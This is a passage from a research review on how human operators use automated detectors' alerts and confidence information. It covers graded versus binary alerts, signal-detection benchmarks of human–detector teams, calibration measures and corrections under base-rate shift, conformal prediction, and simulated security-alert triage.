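A designer can also tell the operator how accurate the detector is, instead of dividing alerts into levels. Du and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in their simulated drone task. The alerts were binary, and an on-screen message showed the same figures throughout each block of 50 trials. One group of participants saw the predictive values of alerts and silences, another saw the detector's overall reliability, and a third saw the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases on which the detector stays silent.

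Each of the 60 participants worked with a weaker and a stronger detector. With the weaker one, the results were:

| Figures shown | Values | Silences accepted without checking | Detection accuracy | Total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts, 92% of silences | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Overall reliability | 74% | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

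Across both detectors, participants who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than either of the other two groups, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. All three groups detected people in the photographs about equally well. The difference came from the tracking task, which participants couldn't see while they were looking at photographs.

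Hit and correct-rejection rates are hard to use because they don't give the probability that a particular alert or silence is correct. Participants needed the base rate, which was 30%, to work that out, but Du and colleagues did not tell them. Someone who mistook "69%" for the chance that a silence was correct would have checked far more silences than necessary, because the true figure was 92%. The confusion would be worse on the job, where targets are much rarer.

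The experiment had no group without figures, so it can't show that the predictive values helped. The hit and correct-rejection rates may have confused people instead. The figures affected how people treated silences but had no significant effect on how often they obeyed alerts. Many graded alerts, including those in the chemical plant, have several levels of alert but only one level of silence, so they may leave out information that would spare the operator many unnecessary checks.

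### Metro baggage and a detector that is right 90% of the time

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested alerts that graded "safe" verdicts as well as alarms, with disappointing results. Graduate students had 9 seconds per image to look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-rays of metro passengers' bags. The detector was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. Each student screened 100 images with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a graded alert, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

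With the binary alarm, students did better as the detector became more reliable. With the graded alert, they did better at 80% reliability than at 70%, but worst at 90%, where their average *d′* was 1.87. The 90% detector alone had a *d′* of 2.56, and students using its binary alarm reached about 2.8. The two types of alert differed statistically significantly only at 90%.

The graded alert contained all the information in the binary one. With the 90% detector, a forbidden item was present in 89% of the "Danger" images, 43% of "Warning", 22% of "Possible safe" and 2% of "Safe". A student who answered "present" to "Danger" and "Warning" and "absent" to the other two would have matched the detector's score of 2.56 without looking at any bags. Zhou suggests that the extra, ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion, but did not measure either.

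This result calls for a lot of caution. Only 18 people's data were usable, six for each level of reliability, so one or two unusual students could have greatly changed the average at 90%. Zhou recruited 21 people but explains the exclusion of only one, who was less accurate than the detector. That reason is questionable because the main finding is that people did worse than the detector. The conference's abstract for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* also gives different statistics from the paper, including a significant overall effect of alert type that the paper does not find.

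In the experiment, 30% of bags contained a forbidden item, a far higher share than at any checkpoint. As a result, 79% of the 90% detector's binary alerts were true, and students could do well by obeying them. If only 1% of bags had contained an item, about 8% of these alerts would have been true, and sorting them by confidence would have been much more useful.

Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable detectors and binary alarms for very reliable ones. The evidence for the first recommendation is weak. At 70% and 80% reliability, detection did not differ significantly between the two types of alert. Students with the 70% detector rated the graded alert higher on some measures of trust, but not significantly.

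### From saved time to more feeds

None of these experimenters varied the number of feeds. Sorkin and colleagues' participants had one display of numbers, and Bustamante and Bliss's students always had two engines. The plant had one line of containers, the pilots had one traffic map, the drones sent four photographs at a time and the metro screeners saw one bag at a time. *FleetScape* (2026) gave pilots 5, 10 or 15 drones for an inspection task but did not compare types of alert. Inspections per drone fell slightly between 5 and 10 drones and by more between 10 and 15. To find out whether graded alerts raise the limit, researchers would have to test both graded and plain alerts with several numbers of feeds.

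Supervising another feed differs from doing more arithmetic. In the chemical plant, participants could do the arithmetic whenever they had a few spare seconds, and neglecting it lost them only a few points. An extra feed produces alerts at unpredictable times, sometimes while the operator is busy with another alert, and the operator may miss targets in it. Doubtful alerts are useful only if someone checks them, and Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest that people stop checking when they have too much else to do.

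In the rough staffing estimate, one operator could handle 10 feeds at 70% utilisation. If graded alerts reduced the time spent on alerts by 14%, as they reduced checks in the chemical plant, the operator could take on one or two more feeds. If they reduced it by two-thirds, as in the airport example, the operator could supervise about 30. Most of this difference depends on whether the operator can safely hurry through bottom-level alerts, which would include three times as many real targets with 30 feeds as with 10.

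Graded alerts could also help without saving any work, because they let the operator deal with the most urgent alerts first. Suppose 12% of alerts are top-level, as in the airport example, and the operator always takes one of these next when any are waiting. In the M/M/1 queue with 10 feeds, the average wait for a top-level alert falls from 2.3 minutes to 46 seconds, while the others wait 2.5 minutes. With 13 feeds, top-level alerts wait about one minute and the others about 11. The operator could therefore supervise 13 feeds and still answer top-level alerts sooner than with 10 feeds and a binary alarm. However, six of the 16 true alerts in the airport example are below the top level, so they would wait about 11 minutes.

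## Why do operators gain less from confidence information than it offers?

People usually make better decisions with a good detector than alone. In several experiments, though, they still did worse than the detector did on its own, and telling them the detector's confidence level made hardly any difference. Signal detection theory gives the best result a person and a detector could reach together, so researchers can measure how far real pairs fall short of it.

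### The best possible pair

Suppose a person with a *d′* of 1.5 and a detector with a *d′* of 3 examine the same item. Each estimates how strong the evidence for a target is, and the pair decides from a weighted sum of the two estimates. The best weights are proportional to sensitivity, so the detector's estimate counts twice as much as the person's. If their errors are independent, the pair reaches:

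*d′*(pair) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(detector)²) = √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.35

Sorkin and Dai published this standard in 1994. On a scale where each party's errors have a standard deviation of 1, targets and harmless items lie 1.5 apart for the person and 3 apart for the detector. The standard squares these distances because it also uses them as weights when adding the two judgments. The weighted sums for targets and harmless items therefore lie 1.5² + 3² = 11.25 apart. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √11.25 ≈ 3.35. The separation is then 11.25 / √11.25 ≈ 3.35 standard deviations.

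If half of the items are targets and both types of error matter equally, the person alone would be right about 77% of the time, the detector alone 93.3% and the two together 95.3%. Although the person is much less accurate than the detector, adding their judgment removes about 30% of the detector's errors. The weights don't need to be exact, since equal weights would give a *d′* of 3.18.

Independence means that, among targets or among harmless items, a mistake by the detector doesn't make a mistake by the person any more likely. This is plausible if the detector tests an object's chemistry while the person looks at its shape. It is less plausible if both examine the same X-ray image and a laptop hides the bomb from both. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the best possible result becomes:

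*d′*(pair) = √((*d′*(person)² + *d′*(detector)² − 2*r* × *d′*(person) × *d′*(detector)) / (1 − *r*²))

With a correlation of 0.25, the pair in the example reaches 3.10. With 0.5, it reaches exactly 3, so the person adds nothing.

How much people's errors overlap with a machine's varies between tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people with AI on several sets of questions, most of them tests of knowledge and reasoning. In most sets, the AI was right where people were wrong far more often than the reverse, so people could have corrected only a few of its errors. In one set, Hidden Agenda, the errors hardly overlapped. An airport would have to measure the overlap on its own images to know what its screeners might add.

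### Worse than the detector alone

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this standard. Participants judged which colour was more common in squares of random blue and orange dots, where one colour made up about 52%. A simulated detector with a *d′* of 3 gave its answer first, in a message such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". A higher number meant the detector was more likely to be right. The researchers told participants that the detector was right 93% of the time, and participants learnt after each picture whether their own answer was correct. The detector's errors came from a random number generator, so they were independent of the participants' errors.

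Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the detector, but they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answers.

A second group saw only the colour. Their *d′* rose by 0.55 with the detector, compared with 0.48 in the group that also saw the number. A third group saw the number and scored points for correct answers, and their *d′* rose by 0.58. There was no sign that the number helped, but the groups, with about 36 people in each, were too small to rule out a slight benefit, perhaps 0.2.

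Bartlett and McCarley compared the pooled results with seven rules for combining two judgements. In the table, the middle column gives the *d′* that each rule would produce for a person with a *d′* of 2, which is close to the participants' unaided level:

| Rule for combining the judgements | Expected *d′* | Participants' *d′* compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight both estimates by sensitivity | 3.61 | 1.00 lower |
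| Weight both estimates equally | 3.54 | 0.92 lower |
| Require less evidence for the detector's answer, by the ideal amount | 3.27 | 0.69 lower |
| Answer "orange" if either does | 3.09 | 0.46 lower |
| Let the more sensitive one decide | 3.00 | 0.29 lower |
| In a disagreement, follow the detector 93% of the time | 2.90 | 0.11 lower |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.42 | 0.27 higher |

Only the top two rules use the detector's number. Participants performed well below even the best rule that ignores it, and only somewhat better than if they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

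Results are similar in more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people searched X-ray images of bags for knives with help from a detector that was right 93% of the time and gave a plain yes or no. Their performance was closest to what the coin-toss rule predicts, and this hardly changed when the researchers varied how common knives were or the timing of the detector's answer. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports equally inefficient use of automated help when people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. Both results show how much of the benefit of automated help people can lose even when no confidence display is involved.

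A confidence display also did not seem to make people any better at distinguishing targets from noise in a sonar experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley (2017), which Du and colleagues describe. People viewed simulated sonar returns and decided whether a target was present, while rings on the display showed how likely a target was.

McCarley worked on all of these studies, so independent replications would be useful. Some independent support comes from the airport screeners who searched electronic devices for bombs. They also found fewer bombs than their detector had flagged, although they rejected most of its false alarms.

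People use a poor detector more efficiently than a good one because the ideal use of a poor detector is to ignore it. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, repeated the dot task with detectors that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and participants came closer to the ideal as the detector got worse. For a person with a *d′* of 2, the 60% detector could add at most 0.06 and the 96% detector about 2, so that person could lose much more of the possible benefit by using the better detector poorly.

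### Why people make so little use of the number

One well-supported explanation is that people give their own view too much weight. When the detector answered "orange", participants in the dot task accepted weaker evidence for orange, but they shifted their threshold only about half as far as they should have. Even without a detector, people often adjust their threshold too little when targets become more common or errors have worse consequences.

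Still, wrong weights alone can't explain the whole loss if people were using the number. Someone with a *d′* of 2 should give their own estimate two-thirds of the weight they give the detector's. To end up with a combined *d′* of around 2.7, as the participants did, they would have to give their own estimate about four times the detector's weight. The participants more likely noticed the colour, gave it some weight and ignored the number.

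Another possibility is that participants didn't understand the number. The instructions said only that higher was better, so participants couldn't have known that a rating of 2.14 meant the detector was 99.8% likely to be right, or that 0.30 meant 71%. So Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried giving the detector's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a further experiment they gave it in words, with or without a spatial display. Participants did about equally badly with every format, so poor formatting is unlikely to be the main problem, at least in this task.

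Base-rate neglect doesn't explain the result either. The participants knew that 93% of the detector's answers were correct, so they didn't need to combine a hit rate with a base rate. Base rates may matter more for operators who know only the hit rate. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people roughly how often an automated system would correct faults on a gauge. The information had no apparent benefit compared with an earlier study that didn't provide it.

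Even if participants in the dot task had reduced the detector's ratings to two levels, as students in the chemical-plant experiments did with four alert levels, they could have gained a lot, so coarse use of the numbers does not seem to explain the shortfall. Suppose a participant had copied the detector whenever its rating was 0.5 or more, and otherwise trusted their own eyes. About 14% of trials had ratings below 0.5, and those trials included two-thirds of the detector's errors. A participant who was right 84% of the time alone would have been right 95.5% of the time with this rule, close to the ideal of 96.4%. Bartlett and McCarley suggest much the same shortcut and conclude that participants probably disregarded the number altogether.

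The same rule would have let participants skip six out of seven pictures with almost no loss of accuracy. So in principle, confidence information can greatly help someone who supervises many feeds, even if it improves each decision only slightly. This calculation assumes that the ratings are correct, which they were here because the researchers generated them from a known formula.

Lack of time doesn't explain the result in the dot task, since each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered and participants had no other task. Operators at work are busier, so a shortage of time may well add to the problem there. Bartlett and McCarley find it plausible that people avoid the effort. Reading a number, remembering it and comparing it with one's own impression takes a little effort on every trial, and people may prefer to make a few more errors. The points in the third experiment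 did not overcome this, but participants received 10 Australian dollars regardless of their score. A screener looking for bombs has stronger reasons to make the effort, but has to make it on thousands more images.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people used each other's judgements much more efficiently than people used a detector with a *d′* of 3 and a stated certainty. People may trust another person more than they trust a detector. If so, training could help operators more than another display format would.

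### Icing and combat identification

Confidence information helped pilots in a flight simulator. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half saw continual updates on its confidence and had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

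Reversing a wrong response is important because a stall caused by ice on the tail can require the opposite control movements from one caused by ice on the wings. Pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit, so they had little evidence of their own and may have found it easier to act on the system's confidence than people who could see the dots. They could also start with one response, watch the aircraft and change their minds, whereas participants in the dot task gave one final answer. The pilots were also experts, and their errors made the aircraft stall. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

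The evidence from combat identification is less clear. Soldiers can carry a device that sends a signal to other soldiers and identifies them as friendly if their equipment replies. In an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), which Du and colleagues summarise, the device was always right when it identified someone as friendly. When it answered "unknown", the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier. Half of the participants knew how likely the device's answer was to be correct, and they relied on it more appropriately than the others.

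Bartlett and McCarley count the same experiment as evidence of inefficient use, because participants shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Both descriptions can be true of someone who goes from ignoring a device to using half of the information it provides. That person relies on the device more appropriately but is still far from the ideal. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature arises because some studies compare people with an uninformed group and others compare them with a mathematical optimum.

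Another difference is that uninformed participants in the combat experiment had no accuracy figure, while everyone in the dot task knew that the detector was right 93% of the time. Getting a first figure may help operators much more than having it refined for each case. A study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), cited by Du and colleagues, is consistent with this. People who worked with four drones chose better strategies and performed better when they knew how often the drones' target recognition was correct.

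In a follow-up to the combat experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that people distinguished targets better when the display combined the device's answer with its reliability than when it showed them separately. A random mesh, which represented the probability by its mixture of elements, also worked better than a pie chart. In contrast, the dot task found no effect of format. One possible reason for the difference is that a combined display takes no extra effort to read.

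Telling people which way a detector tends to err can also change their answers without making them more accurate. In an email quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described later tests of an automatic target detector for rifles. Participants who knew which way the detector tended to err were more likely to err in the same direction. They still detected targets much better with it than without it, whatever its bias.

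### Confidence displays for doctors

Recent medical experiments have found larger savings in time than improvements in accuracy. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports the most direct test of a confidence display. Nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans, and seeing where the AI was uncertain cut their time per review by 15%, from 45.2 seconds to 38.6. They also trusted the outlines more, and the increase was large among junior doctors, but more trust is desirable only if the outlines deserved it.

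Other trials compared people working with and without AI, so they measure the value of the whole system, not of its confidence display. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, four radiologists reading mammograms were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with the AI. The improvement was not statistically significant, and one radiologist got worse, though reading time fell by 19.5%. The AI alone was right 90% of the time. If misses and false alarms were equally common, and the radiologists' errors were independent of the AI's, an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been right about 93% of the time.

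*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* found a larger time saving. The median time per case fell from 6 seconds to 3, and the mean from 28 seconds to 9.5, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. Utilisation depends on the mean, and cutting it by two-thirds would let one reader handle about three times as many cases. But the savings varied widely between readers. One with 17 years' experience went from a median of 9 seconds to 3, while two others hardly sped up. The times alone don't show whether the faster readers still examined each image properly.

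To use a machine's confidence well, doctors also need to know roughly how good their own judgement is. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed data on radiologists who read chest X-rays. Those who were less accurate without AI improved more with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their performance more closely also improved more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

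Working with a machine may change how confident people are. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists and an AI model assessed brain tumours with and without each other's support. Without support, the radiologists were on average about 16 percentage points more accurate when highly confident than when not. With support, the difference was 33 points, so their confidence became a better guide to when they were right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that people's confidence may drift towards the AI's even though their skill hasn't changed. If operators stop doubting their judgments whenever the machine reports high confidence, they lose the independent signal that would prompt a second look.

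Showing operators the reasons for an AI's answer may work better than showing them how certain the AI is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of AI assistance. On cases where the AI was unsure, most kinds did not make people more accurate, but showing them the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected did, because they could better judge when to rely on it. For a baggage screener, the nearest equivalent is probably a frame around the suspicious area. Examining this evidence takes time, though, so it may improve an operator's decisions without letting them supervise more feeds.

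## When is a detector's stated confidence wrong?

The detector's ratings in the dot experiments were always correct. A real detector's ratings come from past cases. They can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the detector moves to another hospital or airport. If only the base rate has changed, developers can correct the ratings with simple arithmetic, but this doesn't work for a new type of weapon or a dirty lens.

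### Measuring and repairing calibration

To check calibration, developers group cases by stated probability and count the targets in each group. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases and gives only three different scores:

| Stated probability of a target | Cases | Targets | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

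A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the stated probability. The points for a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. All three points for this detector lie below the diagonal, so it overstates the chance of a target at every level.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 percentage points. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a target and 0 for a harmless case. A case marked 90% adds 0.01 if it is a target and 0.81 if it isn't. This detector's Brier score is 0.090 (lower is better).

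*Isotonic regression* can correct the scores by replacing each one with the observed share of targets among cases with that score. It merges neighbouring groups where necessary so that a higher score never becomes a lower probability. Here 10% becomes 5%, 50% becomes 30% and 90% becomes 70%. On these 1,000 cases, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.080, though the fit will be less exact on new cases.

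*Temperature scaling* is simpler. It converts each score to log-odds and divides them all by the same number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%, which suits detectors whose scores are too extreme in both directions. It would be wrong for this detector, because its 10% is already too high.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many neural networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling, one of the corrections they tested, reduced one image classifier's expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 16.5% to 1.3%. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training mostly makes it more confident. Their corrections depend on new cases coming from the same source as the cases used for calibration.

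A calibrated detector can still be useless. In this example, 14% of cases are targets, so a program that printed "14%" on every case would have an ECE of zero. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, class this as the weakest form of calibration. The Brier score also depends on *discrimination*, the ability to separate targets from harmless cases, so the program scores 0.120, worse than the overconfident detector.

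### What a good average can hide

When targets are rare, easy and harmless cases dominate the average used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a detector examines 10,000 bags. It gives 9,900 of them a 0.1% probability of containing a threat, which is correct, and the other 100 a 90% probability, though only 10 of those contain one. The ECE is about 0.8 percentage points, which looks excellent. But the operator sees only the 100 alerts, whose stated probability is 80 points too high. An airport should therefore measure calibration separately for each level of alert.

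Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose two airports each get 100 alerts marked 80%, and 95 are true at the first airport and 65 at the second. Together, 160 of the 200 alerts are true, which is exactly 80%, but the stated confidence is 15 points too low at the first airport and 15 points too high at the second. The same can happen with two types of bag or two groups of patients. Whether a detector is calibrated therefore depends on how one groups the cases.

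Smaller groups reveal more of these errors but contain fewer cases. If an airport has had only 20 alerts marked 90%, a detector that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 right, which would make it look at least as accurate as its stated confidence.

### When targets become rarer

Suppose developers calibrated a detector on cases of which 10% were targets, and that it marks a case 90%. An airport then uses it where only 0.1% of cases are targets. To find out what the 90% is now worth, we can work with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

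- odds before the detector looks, at the old base rate: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
- odds after a score of 90%: 0.90 / 0.10 = 9
- strength of the evidence: 9 / (1/9) = 81

Such a score is therefore 81 times as common among targets as among harmless cases. If that is still true at the airport:

- odds before the detector looks, at the new base rate: 0.001 / 0.999 = 1/999
- odds after the same score: 81 × 1/999 ≈ 0.081
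- probability: 0.081 / 1.081 ≈ 7.5%

Any score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. An alert at the airport would need an original score of 99.9% to be 90% likely to be true. A display that rounded to whole percentages would show that score as 100%.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature, while the new base rate requires every score to fall. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues confirmed this on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They calibrated networks on balanced data and tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and temperature scaling alone didn't fix it. A version that also shifted the scores, using an estimate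 of the new base rate, kept calibration error close to zero. On two-class tasks, it led to about 25% fewer wrong decisions on average.

Godau and colleagues created the imbalance by leaving images out of a single collection, so the remaining targets looked the same as before. Their result therefore shows that the correction works when its main assumption holds, but not how often that assumption holds in practice.

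The 2025 RARE25 competition shows how much the base rate can matter for a good detector. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on 11 teams whose software looked for early cancer in images of the gullet. The winning software gave a cancerous image a higher score than a harmless one 92% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of cancers, 32% of its alerts were correct on the full test set, where about one image in eight showed cancer. At a ratio of 1 to 100, which the organisers considered realistic, 3.5% were correct. Applying Bayes' rule to the 32% figure gives 3.3% at that ratio, so the change in the base rate explains nearly all of the drop.

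The correction requires knowing the new base rate. If the airport's true rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the 7.5% would become 14%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that detecting such a change requires cases with known answers, which are scarce. An airport that searches only flagged bags doesn't know how many threats were in the others. To estimate that, it would have to audit some of the bags the software cleared.

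### New targets and faulty sensors

The correction assumes that targets and harmless cases still produce the same scores and only their proportions have changed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same condition in medicine, where a disease may become more common but must show itself in the same way.

A faulty sensor breaks this assumption. Suppose dirt on the scanner makes four times as many harmless bags score 90%, while the scores of threats stay the same. A 90% score is then only about 20 times as common among threats as among harmless bags, and the true probability of a threat is 2%. A display corrected only for the base rate would still show 7.5%.

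A detector may give a new type of weapon the same score as an umbrella. A correction based on the score alone cannot separate them, because raising the weapon's score would also raise the umbrella's. The developers need examples of the new weapon, or another sensor that can tell it from an umbrella.

When a detector moves to a new hospital, it can become less accurate, and its calibration can differ from one condition to another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to find collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in one collection of chest X-rays, then tested them on another. Both networks became worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones. On the new X-rays, one network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2% for collapsed lungs but 18% for fluid, so a single calibration figure for the software would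 have been misleading.

The network that was better at finding collapsed lungs in the original collection was worse in the new one. Heat maps mainly highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases of collapsed lung that it found with high confidence, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. It may have learnt where collapsed lungs usually appeared in the first collection instead of what they look like, though Zhang and colleagues treat the maps as only suggestive.

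They also applied temperature scaling, using 202 images from the original collection. This didn't improve the Brier score on the new X-rays for any of the four combinations of network and disease. It also raised the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers in all four cases, for example from 72% to 76%, but that is weaker evidence against the method because all four temperatures were below 1, which makes a network more confident in every answer, right or wrong.

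Testing several calibration methods on familiar data and choosing the best one may not help either. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven methods on eight AI models for medical images. For pictures of diabetic eye disease, a method's rank on familiar data had little or no relation to its rank on data from elsewhere for most models, and sometimes the order tended to reverse.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

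*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The developers take calibration cases with known answers and record the probability the detector gave each correct answer. They then choose a cut-off that about 90% of these correct answers pass. For a new case, the software lists every answer that passes the cut-off, which may be "harmless", "target", both or neither.

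If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, at least 90% of the lists will contain the right answer on average. This holds even if the detector is poor, although a poor detector will often list both answers. In a triage system, the software can clear cases listed only as "harmless" and send the rest to a person.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so a particular case listed as "harmless" may not have a 90% chance of being harmless. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about the data. The lists can also be right less than 90% of the time in one group and more than 90% in another. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a system that always answers "harmless" meets the guarantee but misses every threat.

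Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found a milder version of this failure in lung cancer data. The "targets" were the 28 of 123 patients who died within two years. At first the system sent every patient to a person for review. After a correction for the base rate, it sent only 43%. Its lists of possible answers still contained the right one 91% of the time, but it cleared 39% of the patients who died.

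Using separate cut-offs for patients who died and patients who survived reduced the share of deaths that the system cleared to 2%, but 96% of all patients then needed review, so it saved almost no work. For a 90% guarantee, this method needs at least nine targets among its calibration cases, or it can't clear anyone. The audit usually had fewer. By the same formula, a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 targets, which requires examining about 99,000 cases if one in 1,000 is a target.

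This was a small retrospective study. With a second model, based on the patients' scans, the system cleared about 41% of those who died, with or without the base-rate correction, so the correction wasn't always the cause. When conditions change after calibration, even the average guarantee no longer holds unless the developers know how to adjust for the change.

### Can people correct the number themselves?

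Perhaps a detector's miscalibration wouldn't matter much if operators learnt to allow for it, as people can in the right conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was more common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. After each answer, participants learnt whether they had been correct.

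With an overconfident AI, participants were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They learnt about as well with an underconfident one. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

People were much less likely to notice miscalibrated confidence in an earlier experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that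 it was underconfident.

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. The calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for either of the others. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but participants trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

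Operators have even less chance to learn than these participants. In the dot task, the AI was wrong half the time and people found out at once. A screener whose alerts are marked 90% confident but are true 7.5% of the time would soon notice that most are false, provided somebody reports what the searches find. Telling 7.5% from 2% would take much longer, since 50 alerts would contain about four threats at the higher rate and one at the lower. An operator who has learnt to discount an overconfident detector may keep discounting it after a software update fixes the problem.

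Even correct probabilities don't always improve people's decisions. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing the AI's confidence made people follow wrong advice less often but reject right advice more often, with no overall gain. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two other experiments in which better calibration didn't lead to better decisions. In one, people did better when the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low.

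A possible reason is that people have their own information. Suppose 200 bags are marked 80%, the screener finds half of them suspicious, and threats are present in 95 of the suspicious bags and 65 of the others. The 80% is correct on average, but too low for the suspicious bags and too high for the others. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez to calibrate the machine separately for different levels of the person's confidence. An airport would then need to record the screener's opinion before showing the detector's confidence.

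### A simulation of security alerts

Security operations centres, whose analysts watch computer networks for attacks, have a similar problem. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a calibrated probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation that takes account of the harm from each type of error. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should investigate whenever the probability of an attack is at least:

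1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

This rule works only if the probability is right. The alert marked 90% in the base-rate example actually has a 7.5% chance of being true, so by this rule the analyst should close it.

No human analysts took part in the evaluation. Chowdhury and Tanvir ran two detection programs on a standard set of network records and applied a fixed rule to each score, as if an analyst always followed it. A study with 40 people is still only a plan. The simulated results were:

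| Rule | Attacks missed, logistic regression | False alarms | Attacks missed, random forest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate at 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Investigate at 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Investigate at 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed rule, in the last row, missed far fewer attacks, but it differs from the others in both calibration and threshold. The simulation didn't test an uncalibrated version with the 9% threshold, so it can't separate the two effects. Most of the improvement probably comes from the threshold, because almost any detector will miss fewer attacks if analysts investigate at 9% instead of 70%. The uncertainty label was supposed to make analysts investigate doubtful alerts below the threshold, but it contributed nothing because it counted alerts as highly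 uncertain only between 45% and 55%, which is already above the threshold.

The researchers also assumed, but did not observe, that analysts apply a 70% threshold to raw confidence scores. With the random forest program, the 70% threshold even did slightly better than the 50% threshold when they weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, because it produced fewer false alarms and hardly any more misses.

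Moving from the 70% rule to the 9% rule would give analysts using the random forest program about 38,000 more alerts to investigate, most of them true. The simulation assumes the analysts would investigate every alert without getting tired or making a mistake.

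## What happens when one operator's detectors differ in reliability?

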